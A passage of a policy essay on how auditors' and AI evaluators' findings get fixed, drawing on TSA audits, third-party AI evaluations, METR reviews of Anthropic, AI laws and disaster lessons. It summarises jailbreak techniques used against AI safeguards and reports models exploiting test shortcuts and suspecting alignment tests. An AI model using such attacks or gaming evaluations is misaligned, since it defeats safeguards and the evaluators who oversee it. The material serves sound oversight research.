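GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) had already concluded that TSA could do more about the weaknesses its undercover tests exposed. In 2015, TSA set up an agency-wide process for repairing them. By September 2018, its inspection office had submitted nine weaknesses, three of them directly related to checkpoints and checked baggage. GAO recorded what had happened to each:

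| Status in September 2018 | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Closed after a change of policy | 1 |
| Had an owner, with a repair under way | 3 |
| Had an owner, but no repair under way | 2 |
| No owner when GAO did its review | 3 |

The eight open weaknesses had been in the process for between four months and two and a half years. The three without an owner had been waiting for four, five and seven months, and TSA assigned owners to them that September. The closed one had taken two years, and GAO did not count it as a success for the new process because the office concerned had changed the policy on its own.

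GAO's main explanation was that TSA had not set deadlines or intermediate goals, had no way to monitor progress, and had not decided who should step in when a repair stalled. TSA officials cited complicated threats, the number of offices involved, and changes in leadership and staff. Two repairs had been delayed for more than two years, one by changes in leadership and the other by changes in personnel. GAO replied that TSA could have set longer deadlines for difficult repairs and adjusted them when necessary.

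TSA also set too low a standard for closing weaknesses. A committee decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and the inspection office tested only some of the repairs, after the committee had closed the weaknesses.

TSA agreed to all nine of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an updated summary of the same audit, TSA's new rules require each weakness to have an owner and a plan within 60 days. Each also gets a senior sponsor and a review every three months, and overdue repairs go to a group that includes the head of TSA. The agency also replaced its unreliable comparison of airport and headquarters tests with specially trained teams that use standardized items.

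GAO has closed all nine recommendations as implemented. It closed the one on deadlines because TSA had rewritten its rules, which did not show that TSA had repaired anything. In June 2019 testimony, also titled *Aviation Security*, GAO reported that the process had still not closed any of the nine weaknesses through its own repairs.

### The dispute over shoes

Secrecy was the main obstacle in another dispute over the same agency in 2025. On July 8, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs TSA, began letting passengers keep their shoes on during screening. Its inspector general then sent undercover testers through checkpoints and found that the scanners could not effectively screen shoes. He warned Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, in an urgent letter dated August 26, according to a senator's statement on Capitol Releases.

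CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had classified a key finding as top secret and restricted it to 13 people. None of them was in TSA's leadership, so the people who would have to fix the problem could not discuss the finding with the auditors. The inspector general asked the department to lift the restriction, without success. Noem testified that all the recommendations had been carried out, but the inspector general wrote on March 4 that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this.

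The agency had 90 days after the November 1 final report to say whether it agreed and what it would do. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote that it had missed this deadline and should withdraw the policy, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026).

The department and TSA reject the criticism, saying they have taken all the recommended steps and citing more than 1,000 red-team tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. But the number of tests doesn't show whether a repair worked. To show that, they would need to tell the auditors how many of the tests involved shoes and how many hidden items screeners missed.

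### What the closed findings had

The few findings that progressed were ones that someone had both the power and a reason to act on. The one weakness TSA closed was the responsibility of an office that could change the relevant policy itself. The weaknesses that stayed open often needed several offices to cooperate, and nobody was responsible for some of them.

TSA's most complete repair took a different route. In early 2016, staff compared X-ray screening results from several undercover testing programs, including the inspector general's. They devised a procedure in which passengers take larger electronics and some other items out of their bags, which gives screeners a clearer image. TSA tried it at numerous airports, found that screeners detected more threats, wrote it into the standard procedure and trained staff nationwide. TSA had thus measured the repair's effect before adopting it,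 which the formal process did not require.

Outside pressure also seems to help. TSA satisfied GAO on all nine recommendations, and GAO received the last of the evidence in August 2020, about 16 months after the report. Each recommendation was addressed to the head of the agency and asked for a specific action, and GAO published its status and decided when to close it. None of this was true of TSA's own weaknesses in 2018. However, the recommendations were much easier to carry out than fixes for those weaknesses, because several required only a new document.

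Evidence also mattered at the Defense Department, where the inspector general closed only one recommendation immediately. The agency that received it neither agreed nor disagreed with it, but could document regular scans of its wireless networks. Such documents can show that a protection exists, but not that a red team can no longer get past it.

These are only a few cases, and the audits cannot show that owners and deadlines caused the repairs. The findings that stayed open may have been harder to fix, especially where airports needed new technology. An AI developer could learn more from its own register by estimating, when each finding arrives, how hard it will be to fix. It could then check whether findings given an owner and a deadline in the first week pass a retest sooner than equally difficult findings that were not.

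## What happens to findings from outside evaluators

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes the status of each of its recommendations and decides when to close one. Outside evaluators of AI (the government institutes, companies and researchers that test a developer's models) usually have no such power. They can report a weakness, but the developer decides whether to fix it and whether to tell anyone.

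### How often developers respond in public

The most complete count is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and divided them into 1,120 distinct findings.

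| Group | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 154 | 86.0% of significant findings |

That leaves 25 significant findings with such a response. Policymakers did little more than the companies. The researchers found documentation that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

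A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on evidence and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Companies therefore cannot easily dismiss the list by saying it uses someone else's definition of danger. But the rule probably leaves out harms that the frameworks don't cover, such as flattery, which OpenAI's framework didn't cover in 2025.

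A response counted only if the company itself published a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited the finding. Suppose a university team reports that a chatbot translates scam emails, and the company retrains the model. This would count if the company wrote in its next system card that it did so because of the team's report, but not if it mentioned only "improved resistance to fraud", because readers could not connect the change to the report. A repair the company never mentioned would not count either, nor would public thanks without a repair.

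The 86 percent could therefore overstate the share of findings that companies left unfixed. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have fixed 102 of the 179 significant findings, or 57 percent, but the public record would look the same as if they had fixed none of the 154. The figure could also understate the share left unfixed, since a published mitigation may not work, and the study did not require the evidence that should be needed to close a finding.

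The sample is also limited to findings that evaluators published, and a company may treat a private warning differently. The reports contain an average of 2.5 findings each, so one neglected report can add several findings to the neglected total. The Belfer Center researchers therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify.

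This is still a serious problem for the evaluators. The university team in the example would not know whether to test the next model for the same fault, warn other developers, or move on. It would have to repeat its work to find out whether the first round had achieved anything.

### Repairs that developers have described

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These accounts are much more specific than most.

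OpenAI's account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hidden instruction that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

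Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. In this longer exchange, the testers attacked again after OpenAI made changes.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes attacks on the company's weapons filters. The government testers got past early versions by inserting false notes that a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid requests in ciphers and split forbidden phrases into harmless-looking fragments. After the testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many forbidden requests, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. Anthropic did not report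 how long the repairs took.

Both companies chose which cases to describe, so their accounts don't show how they treat a typical finding. The accounts do show that a company can publish what an outsider found, what it changed and, in OpenAI's case, how quickly it made the changes, without giving attackers much help.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The testers used OpenAI's Codex to build software that reapplied the jailbreak after each block. The playbook uses the case to argue that tests of safeguards should match the skill of a real attacker, but it does not mention a repair. Researchers making a count like the Belfer Center's would have to look for one in other documents.

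### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside evaluator can also find faults in a company's reasoning. Anthropic writes risk reports that present arguments and evidence about how dangerous its models are. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed several of these reports.

The first was a practice run. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR agreed with the assessment. It had seen drafts with and without the redactions, so it could judge whether the missing passages mattered.

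The next review led to changes. METR examined Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11, 2026, and Anthropic sent METR a new version on March 3. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company also shared an unredacted version and other materials. METR published reviews of both the original and revised reports, so readers can see what it thought of the original argument.

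METR was harsher about another part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. In May 2026, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

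METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and again published two reviews, one of the original and one that allowed for the expected changes. It recommended reading the review of the original. Correcting the miscounted answer would be a small fix, but METR also proposed larger surveys, more detailed answer options and other sources of evidence that would give earlier warning. These changes could improve every later report.

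The most consequential exchange came in November 2026. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI "dramatically" speeding up the company's progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the increase. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two.

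METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two, and that the company thought the overall figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

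On the same day, November 5, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

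The order of events suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already close to making it, so the review doesn't fully explain it. METR corrected the company's public description of where it stood relative to the threshold, which determines what protections others expect it to have, but this did not repair a fault.

### Why some findings are easier to act on

Access affects both what an evaluator can find and how seriously the developer will take it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a group that includes Casper, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and too little time. METR's arrangements with Anthropic varied a great deal even within a few months:

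| METR's work in 2026 | What it received | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
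| Study of research speed, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not already public, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Team inside the company, announced in October | Access like an employee's | Cannot veto the conclusions, but can require some redactions |

The terms in the first row come from METR (2026), and those in the second from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over the new team of six. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The removal of the veto is a gain for METR, but when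 an evaluator can publish a verdict without the evidence, the public has to take a lot on trust.

**Time and computing power.** In a UK AISI hacking test that OpenAI cites, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported a less serious finding, and the developer might have given it a lower priority.

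More access can also correct a false alarm. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When its staff read the records, they found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. If METR had reported only the higher number, OpenAI could have rejected the whole finding once its own staff spotted the shortcuts.

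Another evaluator, Apollo Research, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately perform badly if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's private reasoning, and in 52 percent of samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control version. Apollo would have missed this if it had seen only the answers.

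To reproduce a failure, an engineer needs to know the exact model version, settings and safeguards involved. An outsider who tests the public product may not know these details, and the company may have changed some of them by the time the report arrives. Developers can prevent these problems by giving evaluators a fixed version of the model and keeping it available until the two sides have settled the finding.

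Government institutes can send a finding to engineers they already know. CAISI had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and later expanded them to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press. An academic without an agreement may have only a general address. Stanford HAI, which reviewed the policies of seven AI companies, notes that researchers need accounts, which the companies can restrict, and that many companies block the kinds of requests safety researchers make. If a company's software flags a tester as a criminal, the tester could lose access before reporting anything.

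Informal contact can also help, since company staff know which team is responsible for a problem. But it can become contentious. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 says this happened over communication with METR.

Developers worry about leaks, so evaluators limit which of their own staff can see confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. These limits make developers more willing to share information, but a colleague testing another company's model may never hear about a weakness that both models have.

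Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to protect their unpublished tests as much as developers need to protect their models. An institute such as UK AISI could give the developer some of its successful attacks to help with the repair and keep the rest to test whether the repair worked, as the red team could with the password agent.

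Outside evaluation is still a small part of the evidence developers publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

METR tries to avoid this by relying on donations. Companies give it free access and tokens, but it took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. It therefore had no fee to lose over an unwelcome conclusion, though it could still lose its access. Donations may also be too small to fund the evaluation that companies now plan. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled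 system for funding this work and no standard for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic also writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. A large contract can create a similar interest, because an evaluator who wants it renewed has a reason to be agreeable. In finance, companies also pay their own auditors, but regulators inspect the auditors and can ban them. AI evaluators have no equivalent supervisor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence and its science.

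### Whether the law requires a reply

A developer may have to test a model, disclose a problem or repair it, and these are different duties. Most of the new rules are about disclosure.

| Rule | Outside testing or audit | Disclosure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not required | Safety framework, reports on new models, and critical incidents within 15 days | Not directly |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Safety framework, and critical incidents within 72 hours | Not directly |
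| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Similar to California's | Not directly |
| EU code of practice | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Reports to the authorities, mostly not public | Must bring unacceptable risks down before going ahead |
| White House accord | Outside auditors by the end of 2026 | Unclear | No legal duty |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, and to state in their reports on new models how far those assessors were involved. A developer can comply while barely using them. Red-team findings also seldom count as incidents under the law, because most incident categories require actual harm, and the category for models that deceive their developers excludes deception in tests designed to produce it. However, if a developer promises in its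 framework to fix certain findings, the state can fine it for breaking that promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it too applies to incidents, so a weakness that nobody has exploited may never trigger it. The Illinois law takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

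An annual audit could expose a register full of overdue findings if the auditor asks to see it. An auditor who only checks whether the company followed its own framework could miss a serious finding outside that framework. Developers also replace models several times a year, so an audit may describe weaknesses in models that customers no longer use.

The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to fix what outside evaluators find. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. If a company judges a model's risk unacceptable, it must add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it before continuing. This requirement applies to the model's overall risk, and the company makes the first judgment, so it can leave a particular finding unfixed if it considers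 the remaining risk acceptable.

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding. If an official evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or recall the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without specifying what that means, so a developer and an evaluator who disagree about access could both cite the code.

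Companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, so a company could hire an auditor on time, receive a list of serious weaknesses and leave them unfixed without breaking any law.

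None of these rules gives an outside evaluator a right to an answer about a particular finding. A modest rule requiring the developer to reply in writing within a set period would fill much of this gap. The developer would have to say whether it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it, accepted the risk or disputed the result. US agencies already answer their inspectors general this way, although an agency can miss its deadline, as happened in the dispute over airport shoe screening.

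The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They concluded that formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The comparison does not prove that copying these arrangements would make models safer, because an AI model, unlike an approved drug, may change every few weeks. Outside evaluators still need a reply from the company, especially since frequent changes make it harder for them to check a repair by themselves.

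### Private handling and public tracking

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. If CAISI had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed the flaws, criminals could have used it that day. A working jailbreak for weapons advice may stay dangerous for longer, because other companies' models may have the same weakness.

Developers also want to protect business information. Anthropic said its November redactions removed details "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly self-interest, but there is also a safety argument, since an outsider worried about the speed of AI development would not want every laboratory to copy the fastest one's methods. Companies might also share less if they expected evaluators to publish everything. METR got more data for the November study than it had expected, and might not have got that data without the redactions.

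Critics reply that secrecy leaves the public unable to check anyone's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and the evaluators regretted how much readers would have to rely on their judgment. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and thought the redactions were worth accepting to get it, but suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

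Government testing can be just as opaque. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) criticized the US government for using a secret framework to evaluate advanced models before release. The group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law, sued, and received 132 pages, which in Marcus's view revealed very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a company could advertise that an independent evaluator had examined its model while keeping the evaluator's main objection secret.

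The developers' arguments for withholding the contents of a finding are strong, but their arguments for withholding its status are weak. A developer that splits its records into open and restricted parts could publish some of the open part. Neither an attacker nor a rival would learn much from an entry such as "Serious weakness in protections against biological misuse, reported by UK AISI on May 4, repaired on June 20, retested by UK AISI on July 2." If a case were exceptionally sensitive, the developer could delay the entry or leave out the subject.

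In such a register, companies with the most outside testing would have the longest lists of findings, and a careless reader could mistake them for the most dangerous. Developers might respond by inviting fewer evaluators or by arguing over every severity rating. The register should therefore show how much testing each model has received. The evaluator should set the first severity rating, and any objection from the developer should appear beside it.

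The developer should not be the only one who can mark an entry as repaired. METR already has the right to disclose that a redaction has removed evidence that matters to its conclusions, even if it cannot describe that evidence. Evaluators could have the same right for repairs, allowing them to tell the public that a serious finding was still open after 90 days.

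## Keeping lessons when people and models change

A developer can fix a fault, retest it and close the finding, then see the same fault a year later in a new model. By then the engineer who fixed it may have left, and the team training the new model may not know which training examples corrected the old one. Emergency services have a similar problem, because years can pass between disasters.

### The same lessons, disaster after disaster

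A review of the response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 criticized the lack of a single person in charge. Reports on the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina described similar confusion over command. Donahue and Tuohy (2006) quote all four in *Lessons We Don't Learn*. They interviewed experienced responders, read reports on large incidents from the previous two decades, and spent a day questioning eleven incident managers from major US cities. When asked what went wrong every time, several managers immediately named unclear or competing commands. The other recurring problems were in communications, planning, resources and public relations.

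The managers said that politicians lose interest within months, often before anyone has finished the report, and that fear of blame makes reports vague. They also said that agencies practice new procedures too little, so people fall back on old habits under stress. One responder admitted that writing the report gave the agency a sense of having learned. After the bombing, a chief from Oklahoma City thought the department was ready for its next major incident, but the same problems came back.

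The managers also described a lesson that spread quickly. Within 18 months of the Columbine High School shooting, SWAT teams across the United States had changed how they respond to a gunman who is still shooting. The managers credited frightened parents, a police force that admitted its mistake, and a network that sent the new procedure to every department. Fire services, by contrast, took five years and lost many firefighters before setting up rapid intervention teams that many in the field already knew were needed.

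Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, counted the problems in after-action reports from public health agencies. They searched a US government database for reports on the 2009–2010 H1N1 flu pandemic and three hurricanes. They found 91 that met their first criteria and kept 67, after removing reports that came from other kinds of organization or lacked relevant information.

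The reports contained 179 statements about problems in coordinating the response. Of these, 23 percent concerned confusion over roles and 17 percent concerned poor knowledge of the standard US command system. Role confusion made up 26 percent of the statements about the flu and 18 percent of those about hurricanes, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These are shares of statements, so they don't show how many agencies had each problem. Savoia and colleagues also found that many recommendations were too general to act on. One agency wanted a "robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but did not say what it would contain.

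The longest record comes from efforts to rebuild countries after wars. Lamb's *Unlearned Lessons and the Dual-System Problem* (2017) describes a Washington research center's review of lessons-learned studies. The review identified 15 recurring lessons, such as "coordinate planning" and "set feasible goals", and two-thirds of them were already in a World Bank report from 1949. In 2013 a US inspector general drew seven lessons from the reconstruction of Iraq. All but one, the advice to learn from mistakes, had appeared in a commission's report published two months before the invasion. The US Army War College published Lamb's essay, but the review was informal and unfunded, and its full results were never published.

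Lamb suggests that mistakes get repeated because a lesson has to pass through two complex systems. The first is the government, where a recommendation goes through budgets, laws and agencies, and the resulting action may barely resemble it. The second is the conflict, which that action affects in ways nobody can reliably predict. Lamb calls this the "dual-system problem", and AI developers have a version of it. A lesson can get lost inside the company before anyone changes the training, or the company can change the training as planned and the model still misbehaves. The first failure calls for an owner with more authority and the second for a better training method, so a register should record which one happened. Lamb's idea is still a hypothesis. He had collected 24 sets of possible explanations for repeated mistakes, most of which nobody had systematically tested.

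British inquiries show the same pattern. *Learning the Lessons from Major Incidents* (Coles, 2014), a literature review for the UK Cabinet Office, summarizes Pollock's 2013 study of lessons that recur in public inquiries. The common causes Pollock identified include inadequate training, weak leadership, a culture of blame, and the lack of any way to monitor whether organizations had acted on earlier reports. Coles gives the example of the King's Cross fire of 1987, after which an inquiry recommended better communication between rescuers above and below ground. Organizations had not fully carried this out by 2005, when bombs exploded on the London Underground and rescuers had much the same trouble. The emergency services later adopted shared principles for working together, but the inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena attack criticized them for not making these part of their normal practice.

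The radios are better evidence of a failure to learn than the longer lists are. Any large emergency strains command and communications, so almost every report will include complaints about them. No one finishes learning a lesson as general as "set feasible goals". Two agencies that both complain about communication may also have had different problems. For example, a hurricane can destroy radio equipment, while one agency in the flu pandemic lacked a full list of healthcare providers to contact.

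An AI developer could make the same mistake by recording findings under a broad heading such as "prompt injection", which would probably appear every year even if the company fixed every case it found. To recognize a fault that has returned, the company needs entries as specific as "obeys hidden instructions while filling in forms", with the original attack attached so that somebody can run it again.

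### What happened after Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, the UK government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Like a good red-team campaign, the exercise exposed a serious weakness while there was still time to fix it. It found that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It also raised doubts about whether care homes and other social care services could take the patients that hospitals planned to move out.

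The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) traces what the government did with this result:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A committee of ministers agreed on follow-up work, but did not mention the main conclusion. It never met again. |
| March–April 2017 | A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board drew up a work plan. It left out three ideas from the ministers' meeting, including whether to ask nonessential workers to stay at home. |
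| August 2017 | A senior official warned that the program lacked resources. |
| April 2018 | Ministers reported progress, but work due by early 2018 was unfinished. They promised another update in early 2019. |
| November 2018–November 2019 | The board did not meet. |
| January 23, 2020 | The board met again, as COVID-19 was spreading. |

In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete in the UK. The inquiry gives no UK-wide count for January, but presumably no more than eight were complete when the virus arrived. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 by then, though its unfinished work included expanding social care and making sure protective equipment fitted its wearers.

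Officials said the pandemic work missed its deadline because staff had been diverted to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers said Yellowhammer had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy and had learned more about supplies of medicine. But the inquiry concluded that the pandemic work would have missed its deadline anyway. Urgent events had taken priority over longer-term preparation at least 32 times since 2009.

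The inquiry also blamed bureaucracy, staff turnover and secrecy. Officials wrote plans and guidance instead of building the capacity to deal with an outbreak. Only eight of 42 local emergency-planning groups took part in Cygnus, and the association representing local councils obtained the report only in 2020, after another organization went to court. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand". A manager at an AI company could be similarly reassured by a register that lists an owner for every finding, without checking when any of those owners last acted.

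Completing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps, because Cygnus was about flu. No exercise before COVID-19 covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Another 2016 exercise, Alice, dealt with MERS, a coronavirus disease, but nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on past exercises. Nobody can test that conclusion, but testing, isolation and border controls had all come up repeatedly in exercises between 2003 and 2016.

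AI developers can also miss a danger that no single finding reveals. One red team might report that an agent obeys instructions in emails, and another that a different agent can approve payments. The team responsible for each agent could close its finding with a narrow fix, while a third team builds a product that both acts on emails and approves payments. An attacker might then get a payment approved by sending an email. Somebody needs to review the recorded findings together before the company combines abilities in one product.

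The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts acting as a red team to challenge the planning. It wanted governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that identifies who will do what. It also called for a single online archive and for each government to report to its legislature on its preparedness at least every three years, including which recommendations it has accepted or rejected.

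An update from the UK government (2025) already lists the recommendation on reports to legislatures as closed. This is risky because the duty is ongoing, and a future government could stop reporting while the entry still looked complete. In its response to a later inquiry report, the UK government promised to record its progress on a dashboard. A dashboard helps if it shows evidence that preparations have improved, but a list of completed documents could give the next health secretary the same false reassurance.

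### Why people don't look up old lessons

An archive is useful only if people consult it at the right time. Even in a large one, they may not find the answer to a simple question, as happened with the US military's joint database. In 2002, some NASA managers also told government auditors that they had to search through many irrelevant entries in the agency's lessons system to find the few they needed. Ten years later, NASA's inspector general found that project managers rarely consulted the system or added to it, although agency rules required them to do both.

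The Center for Army Lessons Learned opened in 1985, after the US invasion of Grenada. Its staff maintain an archive, analyze lessons, and send them to Army units. After a unit receives a lesson, its commander still has to change the training schedule.

Surveys suggest that many organizations are dissatisfied with their lessons-learned programs. Fry's *Why Do Lessons Learned Often Fail?* cites a 2020 survey in which 100 respondents rated their own programs 58 percent effective on average, compared with 56 percent in 2017. Fry's own online surveys found average satisfaction of 43 percent across 2,500 responses. People chose whether to answer and judged their own programs, so these scores don't measure how many lessons led to a change.

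Poor search is part of the problem. Donahue and Tuohy found that emergency services used different terms for the same job, and Savoia and colleagues recommended indexing reports by the ability they concern. AI developers can now largely solve this with language models, which can retrieve related findings even when the wording differs. For example, an engineer who wants to give an agent access to email could ask for every past case in which a model followed instructions in text from a stranger.

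But the engineer has to think to ask. Incident managers told Donahue and Tuohy that responders generally had to seek out reports and often did not see how another agency's experience applied to them. Donahue and Tuohy recommended requiring agencies to consult lessons, including those from other organizations, whenever they revise a plan. Similarly, an AI developer could have software automatically send the relevant old findings to anyone who proposes a new ability, changes the training method or removes a safeguard.

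NASA's experience suggests that a rule won't be enough if nobody checks whether people follow it. The person approving the change should therefore ask for a short answer on each serious finding, such as the result of a retest. The list of findings also has to be short, because if every proposal came with 300 old ones, staff would soon approve proposals without reading the list.

### How fast an organization forgets

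Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, turned forgetting into an equation. They studied US shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Their model is

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

K(t) is the yard's stock of knowledge in month *t*, and K(t − 1) is its stock the month before. q(t) is the experience gained during the month, measured by the yard's output. λ (lambda) is the share of knowledge that lasts from one month to the next, so a yard with a λ of 1 would lose none.

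They estimated λ at about 0.75, which means that a yard lost about a quarter of its knowledge every month. If it stopped building ships for a year, it would keep 0.75¹², or about 3 percent. If it kept building at a constant rate, its knowledge would level off at q/(1 − λ), or four months of experience, however long it had been operating.

The result depends heavily on λ:

| λ per month | Left after three months without new experience | Left after a year | Time to lose half |
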